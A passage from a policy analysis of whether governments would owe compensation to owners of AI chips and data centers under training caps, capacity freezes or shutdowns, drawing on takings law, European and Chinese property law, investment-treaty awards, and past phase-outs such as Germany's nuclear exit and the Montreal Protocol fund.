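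*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) dealt with traders who owned objects made with eagle feathers. Federal law banned the sale of these objects, even those acquired legally before the ban. The traders could still keep them, give them away or charge visitors to see them. The Court found no taking, and called the loss of future profits "a slender reed upon which to rest a takings claim".

The case closest to an AI supply contract is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia held a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output for 1918 and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia lost a very profitable contract and received no compensation. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel, which Omnia did not yet own, and had only frustrated the contract.

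A cloud company waiting for chips from Nvidia would be in much the same position as Omnia, and so would Nvidia if a capacity freeze stopped it from delivering. Under *Omnia*, the government would have to compensate suppliers for almost none of the $630 billion of profit they expect on undelivered orders. The $2.4 trillion of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined valuation that depends on growth has even less protection, since most of it isn't backed by contracts.

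Even when the government seizes property, it may not have to pay the owner for the business that depended on it. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Army had taken land where a family grew a special grade of corn for canning. The government paid for the land, but the Court refused to add anything for the canning business, which the family could not restart elsewhere.

### The three limits in American courts

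A training cap restricts how owners use their property, so *Penn Central* applies, and owners would probably lose. The cap would cut the value of the one-gigawatt site in the earlier example by 11% to 24%. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), a federal appeals court found that an 18% loss on an apartment building was too small, and said it knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when the loss was below half. Owners could try to raise the percentage by arguing that their training cluster is a separate property, but courts normally look at the property as a whole.

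The expectations part of the test is harder to predict. Owners would point out that federal officials had encouraged them to build, while the government would cite the draft AI treaties and the lab heads' own September 2026 calls for a slowdown.

Monitoring could also lead to compensation claims. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took property when it gave union organizers a right to enter farms, but the Court exempted ordinary health and safety inspections. Inspections of chips in the owner's building would probably fall under that exemption. An order to move the chips to a government site looks more like a seizure, even if the owner keeps legal title and can still use them remotely, but no court has decided such a case.

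Under a capacity freeze, owners of unbuilt data centers would have almost no claim, because they would still have their land and money. The owner of a half-built site would have a stronger claim. In the earlier example, such an owner lost 70% of what it had spent, which is above the level at which courts start to take these claims seriously but below the loss in *Mugler*. The outcome is uncertain for delivered chips that the owner is barred from installing, because the loss is severe but the Court said in *Lucas* that owners of movable goods should expect such risks.

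How long a limit lasts also matters. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking and that courts should judge such bans case by case. It added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". A five-year cap or freeze would be much longer than that and would last most of a chip's useful life.

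The legal result of a shutdown depends heavily on what the owner has to do with the chips.

- If the owner must surrender them, *Horne* requires payment. For the one-gigawatt site, that would come to about $25 billion if the court used the hardware's book value and up to $31 billion if it used the chips' expected earnings. The loss on the building would probably go unpaid.
- If the owner must switch them off but may keep them, the government will cite *Mugler* and *Andrus*, and the owner will reply that the chips have no other use. Either side could win.
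- If the owner must destroy them, the precedents point in different directions. The Supreme Court refused in 1952 to compensate oil companies for depots that the Army had blown up in Manila as Japanese troops approached. But that was in the middle of a battle.

In 2018, federal officials classified bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. A federal appeals court refused to compensate the owners in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), because Congress had banned machine guns long before and had let officials interpret that ban. No comparable law covered AI chips when companies bought them, so this reasoning would help the government less in a shutdown.

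Collecting the chips makes cheating much harder than leaving them switched off in thousands of buildings, but under these rules it also creates the clearest duty to pay. A government trying to save money might therefore leave the chips where they are, even though that kind of shutdown is the hardest to verify.

### When a permit or a half-built site becomes a protected right

American towns, counties and states have begun pausing data center construction. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* cites a count of at least one hundred moratoria. The resulting lawsuits give some idea of how far along a project must be for the law to protect it. Most are about vested rights, meaning permission to build that a later rule cannot take away. The law firm Vorys explains that in some states the right vests when the developer files a complete application or receives a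 permit. Other states also require the developer to have spent substantial money in good faith after the approval.

In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer planned a 750-megawatt site for data center work and cryptocurrency mining. In October 2025, the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the zoning already allowed a data center there. The company's complaint, Eco TIP (2026), claims that the permit immediately gave it a vested right. The county adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026, after the company had made much of its $11 million investment in the plan. A state judge exempted the project, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*.

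A developer in Lordstown, Ohio, bought land in February 2025 and sent the village a draft site plan that October, about two weeks before the village banned data centers. Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026) reports that the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the village. The developer might have had a right to a decision if it had completed every step needed to apply for a zoning permit, but it had only bought the land and started the first step.

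New York uses a similar dividing line. Its July 2026 order pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, unless officials had already judged the application complete. A bill the legislature passed in June would have exempted projects that had begun construction, but the order has no such exemption, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A developer who had broken ground but still needed a state permit could therefore be left with a half-built site.

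Plaintiffs in other cases argue that the local government had no power to impose a pause or failed to justify it. A developer sued Hill County, Texas, for $100 million, partly because Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The county repealed its moratorium two weeks after adopting it. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that the developer then dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports a ruling that the California county had too little evidence of an immediate threat to justify an emergency moratorium.

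Developers also lose some of these suits. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had, though the developer may file again. Identifying the property interest is difficult for data centers because one company may own the land, another the building and a third the chips.

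So far these cases have produced exemptions, repeals and legal fees, but no large award of compensation. The threat of a lawsuit has still been effective. Forsyth County, North Carolina, dropped a proposed moratorium after its attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

Vested rights would give these developers little protection against a national limit, because those rights come mostly from state law, which cannot block an act of Congress. A developer with a permit from Chatham County could not use it to escape a federal capacity freeze, but could claim compensation under *Penn Central*, using the permit as evidence that it reasonably expected to build. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned American data center capacity is in states that back a pause. Developers there would find it harder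 to claim that a national freeze surprised them.

Congress could reduce the number of claims with methods that Columbia Law School recommends to towns. These include a short, definite term for the freeze, exemptions for applications already filed, and hardship exemptions for owners whose property would otherwise have no use. Under a hardship process, owners must also prove their loss to officials before going to court. But each exemption allows more computing power than a strict freeze would.

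### Europe

Most European countries have accepted a rule in the European Convention on Human Rights that protects "possessions". The European Court of Human Rights counts future income as a possession only once a person has earned it or has a legally enforceable claim to it. When Britain banned most handguns, the government had a scheme to pay for surrendered guns, but a British gun dealer, *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd*, also wanted payment for the business it would lose. The Court rejected that claim in 2000 on the basis of this distinction.

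For a European data center, rent that a customer already owes counts as a possession. Rent due under a signed lease may also count if the lease remains enforceable after the limit takes effect. Profit from customers who have not yet signed does not count as a possession.

When a state takes property outright, the European Court of Human Rights normally requires a payment reasonably related to the property's value, which can be less than the full market price. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), Britain had nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 but valued them as of 1973 and 1974, before the plan could affect their prices. The Court accepted this method even though high inflation had since made the payments worth much less. A government could rely on this case to justify valuing chips as of a date before it announced a limit.

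When a state only restricts how property is used, the Court asks whether the rule strikes a fair balance between the owner and the public. Compensation is one factor among several, and a transition period may be enough. National constitutions can give owners more protection, as Germany's did for some losses from its nuclear phase-out.

### China

China's Constitution lets the state expropriate private property in the public interest but requires it to pay compensation. Article 117 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, applies this to movable goods as well as land and requires the compensation to be "fair and reasonable." Detailed valuation rules exist for houses but not for AI chips, so officials would have considerable freedom in setting the amount.

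China's Foreign Investment Law gives foreign owners a similar guarantee. The Administrative Licensing Law also requires an agency to compensate for losses when it withdraws a valid permit because the law or circumstances have changed. The owner of an approved data center could invoke that rule after a capacity freeze.

China has no general equivalent of the American rule that a regulation can be a taking if it goes too far. An owner who had to stop training models but kept the chips would have little legal basis for claiming compensation, and Chinese courts cannot strike down a national law. When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, it announced no general compensation. Many of the largest owners of Chinese data centers are state-controlled companies, and the government can move losses among them without anyone bringing a legal claim.

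### Investment treaties

An investment treaty lets a foreign investor bring a claim against the host country before a panel of arbitrators instead of a local court. More than 2,600 such treaties are in force. They typically forbid expropriation without compensation and require "fair and equitable treatment", which arbitrators often read as protecting investors who relied on a specific government promise.

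Only foreign investors can bring claims under an investment treaty, so Microsoft could not use one against the United States. The United States has no investment treaty with China, and no treaty that allows such claims with many countries that host American data centers, including Germany, Britain, Ireland and Japan. A company can sometimes get around this by investing through a subsidiary in a third country that has a treaty with the host country.

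*AI Data Center Buildout*, a 2026 note from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that represents investors in such disputes, advises investors to consider arranging their ownership before a dispute becomes foreseeable. The note is marked as attorney advertising, and the firm would earn fees from these claims, so it has an interest in making them look promising. The note is still good evidence of what claimants will argue. It suggests that lenders, bondholders and holders of permits or grid connections may have claims in addition to those of the company that owns the data center. If tribunals accepted all of these claims, governments could pay more than once for the same empty building.

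Some claims could fail because of their timing. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain cigarette packaging, then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of process. An AI company that restructured after governments had announced a limit would face the same objection, which depends on whether the dispute was foreseeable at the time of the restructuring. Researchers' draft treaties probably do not make a dispute foreseeable yet, because no government has adopted one.

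#### How tribunals calculate awards

Under a principle from the *Chorzów Factory* case (1928), a state that breaks international law must make full reparation by restoring the situation that would probably have existed without the breach. This resembles the stranded value formula, but tribunals disagree about how much uncertain future value to count.

| Case | Project | Award | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
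| *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000) | Landfill, built but never opened | $16.7 million | Money spent |
| *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017) | Silver mine, never built | $18.2 million | Money spent |
| *Rockhopper v. Italy* (2022) | Offshore oil field, never developed | €190 million, later annulled | Projected profits |
| *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* (2019) | Copper and gold mine, never built | $4.1 billion plus interest | Projected profits |

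Metalclad asked for about $90 million based on its landfill's future profits. The tribunal refused because the landfill had never operated and so had no record from which to forecast profits. Bear Creek claimed $522 million for its mine and received about 3% of that, because strong local opposition made it doubtful that the mine would ever have opened. Tethyan's owners had spent a little over $200 million on exploration and studies when a Pakistani province refused them a mining lease. The tribunal in their case found the plans detailed enough to forecast decades of profit. In a 2022 settlement, one owner, Barrick, returned to develop the mine, and the other, Antofagasta, left with $900 million.

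The choice of method would matter just as much for a half-built data center. Suppose the owner has spent $10 billion, needs another $34 billion to finish, and could sell what is there for $3 billion. A tribunal that repaid money spent, minus the sale value, would award $7 billion. If the finished site would have been worth $54 billion, the project was worth $20 billion before the limit, and a tribunal that counted projected profits would award $17 billion. If the finished site would have been worth only $38 billion, the same method would give $1 billion. A signed 15-year lease would make the higher forecast much easier to defend than Metalclad's was.

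*Rockhopper* is the closest of these cases to a capacity freeze. Boston University's *Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (2022) describes how a tribunal ordered Italy to pay Rockhopper, a British oil company, more than €190 million for refusing it an offshore concession. Italy had banned drilling near its coast, but the tribunal held that Rockhopper had a right to the concession because its project had already passed environmental review. An annulment committee threw out the award in June 2025 because one arbitrator had failed to disclose past criminal proceedings against him in Italy. The committee did not decide whether the tribunal was right about the concession, so another tribunal could use the same reasoning.

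#### Public welfare and national security

Governments have two main defenses. The first is that a state need not pay for losses caused by a fair and general rule that protects the public. A tribunal accepted this in *Methanex v. United States* (2005), after California banned a gasoline additive that was polluting its water. Many newer treaties include similar language. The defense is much weaker if the state seizes property or breaks a specific promise.

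A government's specific promise to an investor can strengthen a claim for compensation. After Spain cut the guaranteed prices it had offered to solar and wind producers, investors brought more than fifty cases. Quinn Emanuel reports that tribunals were more willing to side with Spain when investors had relied only on general legislation, while investors with individual assurances recovered large sums. An AI company with a signed tax agreement or a named grid allocation would have a better claim than one with only ministers' general praise for AI.

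A poorly run pause can also break a treaty. Ontario stopped offshore wind projects in 2011 to allow more research, although the American-owned developer Windstream already had a power contract. A NAFTA tribunal criticized the province for doing little of the research and leaving the company unsure whether its project could go ahead, and awarded Windstream 25.2 million Canadian dollars. A capacity freeze with regular reviews and a clear end date would be easier to defend.

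The second defense is national security. Some treaties let the state decide what its essential security requires, so a tribunal can review little beyond whether the state acted in good faith. Others let the tribunal decide. In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016), India had canceled a satellite contract and said it needed the radio spectrum for defense. The tribunal accepted this for 60% of the spectrum and held India liable for the rest. A tribunal might similarly accept a training cap on security grounds but ask why the state also closed data centers that ran only old, harmless models.

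Countries that agreed on an AI limit could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the same agreement that complying with the limit does not breach their investment treaties. This statement would not bind countries outside the agreement, whose investors could still sue.

#### The estimate for fossil fuels

Nobody has counted how much AI investment is protected by treaties, but Tienhaara and colleagues did this for oil and gas in *Investor-state disputes threaten the global green energy transition* (2022). They started with 55,206 oil and gas projects, identified each one's foreign owners, and checked whether a treaty between the owner's country and the host country allowed claims. About 19% of the projects were protected. The researchers then estimated the present value of the profits those projects would have made at various oil and gas prices.

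In the first scenario, which follows the International Energy Agency's plan for net-zero emissions, governments cancel projects that companies have not yet decided to build. Claims could reach $234 billion. Also canceling projects already under development would add as much as $106 billion, for a total of $340 billion. Boston University's *Chart of the Week* compares this total with the $321 billion that governments worldwide spent on climate finance in the 2020 fiscal year.

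The $340 billion is the most investors could claim for these projects, because it assumes that prices are high, that every protected investor sues and wins, and that tribunals award the full projected profit, as in *Tethyan*. But the study is too narrow, since it leaves out coal, pipelines and gas terminals, as the researchers explain in The Conversation.

For AI, the same method would probably give a small share of the total loss. Only about $190 billion worth of the running chips and data centers is outside both the United States and China, and some of that belongs to local owners. Treaty claims could still influence governments. According to Tienhaara (2026), a former New Zealand climate minister acknowledged that the country held back from a faster phase-out of oil and gas partly because it feared such claims. A small country that hosts one very large foreign data center might hesitate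 to join an AI limit for the same reason.

### Which claims would probably succeed

The table covers cases in which the limit treats domestic and foreign owners alike and no government has promised the owner anything specific. Such a promise would strengthen most of the treaty claims.

| Loss | United States | European human-rights law | China | Investment treaties (foreign owners only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
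| Chips the government seizes | Likely paid | Likely paid, perhaps below market value | Likely paid, at a price officials largely control | Likely paid |
| Chips the owner must switch off or destroy | Arguable | Arguable | Unlikely | Arguable |
| Delivered chips the owner may not install | Arguable | Arguable | Unlikely | Arguable |
| Money spent on a half-built site with final permits | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, if officials withdraw the permit | Arguable |
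| Money spent on a site without permits | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Lower rents under a training cap | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Profit on signed orders not yet delivered | Unlikely | Arguable, if the claim is enforceable | Unlikely | Arguable, if tied to an investment in the host country |
| Expected growth value | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

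## What past phase-outs and bans paid for

In none of the cases below did a government pay for profits from investments that owners had not yet made, which is what expected growth value consists of. Some governments did pay for other lost income. Germany paid nuclear utilities mostly for electricity they never generated, and Denmark paid mink farmers for years of future income. American brewers, who owned valuable plants, received nothing when Prohibition began. These cases only partly support the common view that governments that phase out an industry pay for its physical assets and rarely for its owners' lost expectations.

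The distinction between assets and expectations is also blurry, because the market value of a power plant depends on what it is expected to earn. A payment therefore covers expected profit if the government calculated it from market value, but not if it used book value.

### Germany's nuclear exit

In 2002 Germany gave each nuclear plant an allowance of electricity it could still generate before closing. In late 2010 Parliament raised the allowances enough to keep the plants open 12 more years on average. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Parliament canceled the increase and set fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

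E.ON said it had lost €8 billion and Vattenfall €4.7 billion, while analysts put RWE's loss at €6 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim*. These losses total €18.7 billion, close to the €19 billion maximum for the utilities' claims reported in Lincoln Daily News' *German utilities set for compensation after court win on nuclear*.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) upheld the exit and rejected most of what the utilities wanted. As the court's summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act is for the most* (2016), explains, the law was not an expropriation because the state acquired nothing. It only limited how owners could use their plants, and such a limit requires payment only if it would otherwise be unfair. The court reached a different result for each kind of loss:

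- **The canceled 2010 increase.** The state owed nothing. Parliament had granted the increase as a matter of policy, the companies had done nothing to earn it, and they'd had only months to adapt to it.
- **The 2002 allowances.** RWE and Vattenfall could not use all of theirs before the closing dates, and the state had to make up for this. The allowances were themselves compensation for the original phase-out, so the owners had a particularly good reason to rely on them.
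- **Recent investments.** The state owed something for money that owners had spent because of the increase, but only between October 28, 2010, when parliament voted for it, and March 16, 2011, when the government announced a moratorium.

Owners who had invested relying only on a coalition agreement or a bill did so at their own risk. By that standard, a company that bought AI chips relying on a newly passed law might have a claim, but one that relied on a bill would not.

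The court also said that payment need not equal the full value of the loss. In 2018 parliament passed a compensation law that would have cost up to €1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The law required owners to try to sell their unused allowances to other utilities first. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court found the law inadequate, partly because owners couldn't know which offers they had to accept and might end up with nothing if they refused a low one. An AI scheme that subtracted resale value from compensation would have the same flaw unless officials told owners beforehand what price they would consider reasonable.

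The government then negotiated a settlement. Its bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), set the total at €2.43 billion. Of that, €142.5 million, or 6%, was for investments that the cancellation had made worthless. The rest was for electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could not generate themselves. Officials took actual power prices from 2019 onward, subtracted the full cost of generation and made further adjustments, which gave €33.22 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, RWE received €860 million for 25.9 million megawatt-hours. Vattenfall could still sell 13 million megawatt-hours of its allowance to E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, so for that electricity the government only topped up the price, by about €19 per megawatt-hour.

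In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's arbitration claim, which Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase out legal disputes for 2.9b* puts at just under €4.7 billion. A senior official said the payout was significantly lower than the companies had expected, while the environmental group BUND called it much too high (Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*).

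The settlement came to about 13% of the €19 billion. Vattenfall received 30% of its stated loss, RWE 15% of the analysts' estimate, and E.ON about 0.5%. E.ON had enough reactors to use up its 2002 allowances in time, so nearly all of its loss came from the canceled increase.

Most of the money therefore compensated for lost profit. Germany paid for profit lost on the 2002 allowances because they were part of a bargain in which the owners had given something up. It didn't pay for profit lost on the 2010 increase because that was a political favor.

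### Germany's coal exit

Germany's 2020 coal law used auctions to close hard-coal plants. Owners bid the payment per megawatt they would accept to stop burning coal. The maximum bid fell from €165,000 in 2020 to €89,000 in 2023, and owners who waited risked having to close later without payment.

In the first auction, the regulator accepted bids covering 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million. RWE won €216 million of that for two plants, which left about €100 million for all the other winners, including Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg. Moorburg had opened only in 2015 and cost about €3 billion, so Vattenfall recovered at most about 3% of its cost. Vattenfall bid that low because the plant had poor prospects, and it had already written off much of the investment. Paying it the construction cost would have compensated it for losses that the phase-out did not cause.

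With a similar auction for AI chips, officials would not need to forecast inference rents. But the auction would work only if owners competed and believed the government would pay nothing to those who held out. Four companies own about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so competition might be weak.

For lignite, a low-grade coal that companies burn near the mine, the German government negotiated directly with the two main producers and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion. No court had ordered these payments, so the European Commission treated them as state aid and had to approve them. The nuclear settlement needed no formal approval as long as it paid no more than the Constitutional Court required.

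PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* describes a payment in two stages. The first covers the extra costs of closing early, such as support for workers, restoring mined land and lost interest on the savings set aside for that work. The German government put these costs at €1.2 billion in 2024. The second covers forgone profits, which officials will calculate by formula when each plant closes, between 2028 and 2038. If carbon prices have made a plant unprofitable by then, LEAG should receive little or nothing for its forgone profits. This solves much of the baseline problem, because nobody has to forecast power prices a decade ahead.

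Germany agreed to pay RWE a fixed €2.6 billion for closing its lignite plants early. During the European Commission's investigation, Germany changed how it calculated RWE's forgone profits, to show that this sum was justified (NS Energy's *The aid will compensate RWE for the early phase-out of its lignite-fired*). The Commission found that the forgone profits were worth more than the aid and accepted the payment as "necessary, appropriate and proportionate", DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* reports. RWE had meanwhile agreed to leave coal in 2030, up to eight years sooner than planned. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase out of coal* (2023) confirms that the original €2.6 billion covers the earlier date, without any increase. The original payment may have been generous, or RWE may have expected little profit from coal after 2030.

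The contracts date from 2021, but approval took years, and LEAG signed its final agreement only on December 11, 2025, with a first installment due at the end of that month (Linklaters, 2025). AI chips would lose most of their value during a delay like that, so a compensation scheme for them would need to set its valuation date early and pay interest.

Germany also promised its coal regions up to €40 billion for new infrastructure and jobs, about nine times the maximum payment to the two lignite companies. Making a phase-out politically acceptable can therefore cost far more than compensating owners.

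### The Dutch coal ban

In 2019 the Netherlands passed a law that bans burning coal for electricity, with a deadline of 2030 for the newest plants. RWE's plant at Eemshaven had opened in 2015, so the law limits it to about 15 years on coal instead of the 40 RWE might have expected. RWE sought €1.4 billion in arbitration. It also sued in the Dutch courts, as did Uniper, which owned another new plant.

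The District Court of The Hague rejected their claims in November 2022. It agreed that the law interfered with their property but found the burden fair. The companies had known when they decided to build that governments might restrict carbon emissions, the law gave them ten years to adapt, and they could convert the plants to burn biomass. Both companies also dropped their arbitration cases, Uniper as a condition of its rescue by the German state.

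The same government did pay when it acted quickly. It closed Vattenfall's older Hemweg plant at the start of 2020, five years before other plants of similar age had to stop using coal, and paid €52.5 million. Then it limited all coal plants to 35% of their capacity from January 2022, with very little notice, and lifted the limit that June when gas supplies from Russia became uncertain. RWE received roughly €330 million for the profits it lost in those months, but nothing for the loss of coal power after 2030.

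The Dutch government also offered Onyx, the owner of a third new plant, up to €212.5 million to close early. Onyx declined after power prices rose. The amount an owner would accept to close voluntarily depends on the market at the time, and it could be very high during an AI boom.

For AI, the Dutch cases suggest that a training cap announced several years ahead would cost governments much less than one that took effect within weeks. But advance notice also gives developers time to finish the training runs that the cap is meant to prevent, so a government that thinks the danger is close may have to accept the higher cost of a cap that takes effect quickly.

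### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of compliance for developing countries. The Fund is the closest precedent for an international AI limit because it paid to win the consent of governments that could have stayed out. Access to this money was a major reason China ratified, according to *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*.

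The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the list of costs the Fund can cover, which include converting a factory, retraining its staff, and "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of capacity that the owner does not replace. The list does not name lost profits, but some of the money for closing production was hard to distinguish from compensation for them.

India's CFC producers were to receive $82 million over ten years for losses from keeping to falling production ceilings, according to Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000). A producer that sells less each year mainly loses the profit on the sales it no longer makes. edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs* quotes a government statement that this was all India would get from the Fund for ending production. India made about 22,600 tonnes of CFCs a year, so the grant was about $3,600 per tonne of yearly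 output. If the money came in equal annual installments, it was worth about $50 million at the start, at a 10% discount rate.

China agreed in 2013 that by 2030 it would stop making HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many uses. In return, it would receive up to $385 million. It also agreed to retire idle surplus capacity, as ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) reports. Without that condition, a country could close its working factories, collect the money and start up the idle ones.

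Russia was not eligible for the Fund because the protocol did not class it as a developing country. Ten donor countries instead committed $19 million to help close its CFC and halon factories, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility (edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*). The American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, received no such help, and the United States taxed CFCs while phasing them out. DuPont owned factories just as Indian companies did, but its government had already joined the agreement and did not need to buy its consent. DuPont also expected to sell the substitutes.

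The Fund uses cut-off dates so that companies don't build factories just to be paid for closing them. It does not pay for CFC capacity installed after July 25, 1995, or for HCFC capacity installed after September 21, 2007. A separate climate program under the Kyoto Protocol created a similar incentive. Chemical companies earned so much from destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making one HCFC, that some had reason to make more of that HCFC just to produce the gas.

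A cut-off date for AI chips would matter even more because the stock is so new. If governments paid only for chips and buildings bought before 2026, they would exclude more than 60% of the book value of the four largest hyperscalers' AI property. Owners of the excluded property would argue that nobody had warned them, so the fairest cut-off is probably the day governments announce that they are negotiating a limit.

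Donors also tried to avoid paying for sales to other countries. In 1995 the European Union, the United States and five other countries proposed that the Fund not cover factories to the extent that they produced for export, according to a draft decision from UNEP. The equivalent for AI would be to exclude a member country's data centers if they mainly serve customers abroad. This would reduce the bill, but a country that hosts many such data centers would have less reason to join.

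The study of China's compliance also found that funding a whole sector worked far better than funding individual projects, because it closed major loopholes. When a fund pays one factory to close, another can expand. An AI fund could pay a country to keep its total computing power under a ceiling, and let the government divide the money among owners.

### Older buyouts and bans

Alberta agreed in 2016 to pay three power companies 97 million Canadian dollars a year until 2030, or about 1.36 billion in total, for ending coal power early. The payments covered the share of the plants' book value that matched the years of operation they would lose after 2030, but not lost profits above book value. Westmoreland, an American company whose mines supplied some of the plants, got nothing and brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2022 for lack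 of jurisdiction. Nvidia and other suppliers of AI companies might also get nothing under a scheme that pays only the owners of data centers.

When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. Commissioners valued the enslaved people at about £45 million, using sale prices from 1822 to 1830, so the cash covered around 44% of that. The law also forced most of the freed people to work for their former owners without pay for several more years, which gave the owners much of the remaining value. The freed people received no compensation. The owners had many allies in Parliament, and abolition might not have passed so soon without the payment.

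US Prohibition gave the alcohol industry a year's notice and no compensation. Brewers could sell their equipment or make soft drinks and ice cream, but many breweries had little other use. In 1919, the Supreme Court rejected a distiller's claim against an earlier wartime ban, partly because that law allowed more than seven months to sell existing stock. This fits the reasoning in *Mugler v. Kansas* and shows that owners of physical assets are not guaranteed compensation when the government lets them keep those assets.

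Australia and Britain paid owners for the guns they banned. Australia bought back about 640,000 firearms in 1996 and 1997 for around 300 million Australian dollars, using price lists that reflected the guns' value before the ban. It raised the money through a temporary income tax levy. Britain paid about £90 million for 162,000 handguns and related equipment after banning most handguns in 1997. Owners could take a flat £150 for a gun, accept a listed price or ask for a valuation. Britain did not pay dealers for the business they would lose.

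The American tobacco buyout of 2004 is harder to reconcile with the idea that only physical assets are compensated. Since the 1930s, federal quotas had limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, which kept prices high. A quota was only a government permission, but farmers bought, inherited and rented out quotas like land. When Congress ended the system, it paid quota owners $7 per pound and growers $3 per pound over ten years. The payments totaled about $10 billion and were funded by a special charge on tobacco companies. The farmers kept their land and could keep growing tobacco, so Congress was compensating them for losing a profit that its own rules had created.

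In July 2021, by contrast, China banned companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects and offered them no compensation, even for classrooms and contracts that the ban made useless. It also barred foreign investment in such companies. Officials had blamed the industry for exhausting children and driving up the cost of raising them. Shares in the largest tutoring companies fell by more than half within days. One of them, New Oriental, spent about 20 billion yuan on refunds, severance and ended leases. Its founder wrote in early 2022 that its market value had fallen by 90% and its revenue by 80%, and that it had dismissed 60,000 people.

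### Restrictions on AI so far

The United States has already blocked sales of AI products at short notice, and there is no sign that it compensated any of the companies affected. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the 2025 export rule on its H20 chip, largely for physical stock, which is the kind of loss governments are commonly thought to compensate. In August 2025 the government instead agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, so Nvidia would have had to pay to regain part of its market.

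In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as an October analysis in Lawfare describes. The order came on June 12, and the models returned on July 1. If the withdrawal cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for those 19 days, the loss would be about $350 million at the company's third-quarter rate of $67 billion a year. No payment to Anthropic is publicly known.

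Both cases involved export controls, which companies know can change quickly, and neither made an owner surrender anything. Nvidia could still sell the chips elsewhere, and Anthropic kept its models. The cases are useful evidence about temporary bans on sales but provide little evidence about a shutdown that destroys hardware. Both companies also needed the government's goodwill for future licenses, which may have discouraged them from suing.

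### Mink farms

Denmark ordered the killing of all its farmed mink, about 15 million animals, in November 2020 because a mutated coronavirus had spread from mink to people. It also banned mink farming until the end of 2022. Farmers could in principle have started again afterward, but Denmark compensated them as if their businesses were finished. In January 2021 it agreed to pay for the animals, the equipment and about ten years of lost income. This was estimated to cost up to 19 billion Danish kroner, around $3 billion, including money for companies that depended on the farms. Fur prices had been low for several years, so some farmers may have received more than they would have earned.

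This was much more generous than compensation for physical assets alone. The government was in a weak position because it had no legal authority to order the killing of healthy mink outside the infected areas. The agriculture minister resigned over this, and the government needed other parties' votes to make the ban lawful. Few people blamed the farmers for the virus.

The Netherlands also ended mink farming, through a 2013 law that gave farmers until 2024 to stop. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the state did not owe them compensation for lost income. When the virus reached Dutch farms in 2020, the government moved the deadline forward by about three years and set aside more than €150 million for the farmers. As with coal, the Dutch government paid mainly for shortening the transition period it had promised.

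### The cases compared

| Case | Payment | How the government set it | Left out | Share of claims or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear exit | €2.4 billion | Lost profit on 2002 allowances; some investments | The 2010 increase | 13% of claims |
| German hard coal, first auction | €317 million | Owners' bids | Value above the bid | At most about 3% of Moorburg's cost |
| German lignite | Up to €4.35 billion | Forgone profits; LEAG's closure costs | Anything above the maximum | Less than RWE's forgone profits |
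| Dutch coal ban, new plants | Nothing | Ten years' notice instead | All losses | 0% of RWE's €1.4 billion claim |
| Dutch limit on coal output, 2022 | About €330 million to RWE | Lost output | | Not known |
| Multilateral Fund | $82 million to India for CFCs; up to $385 million to China for HCFCs | Negotiated costs of ending production | Capacity built after cut-off dates | Not known |
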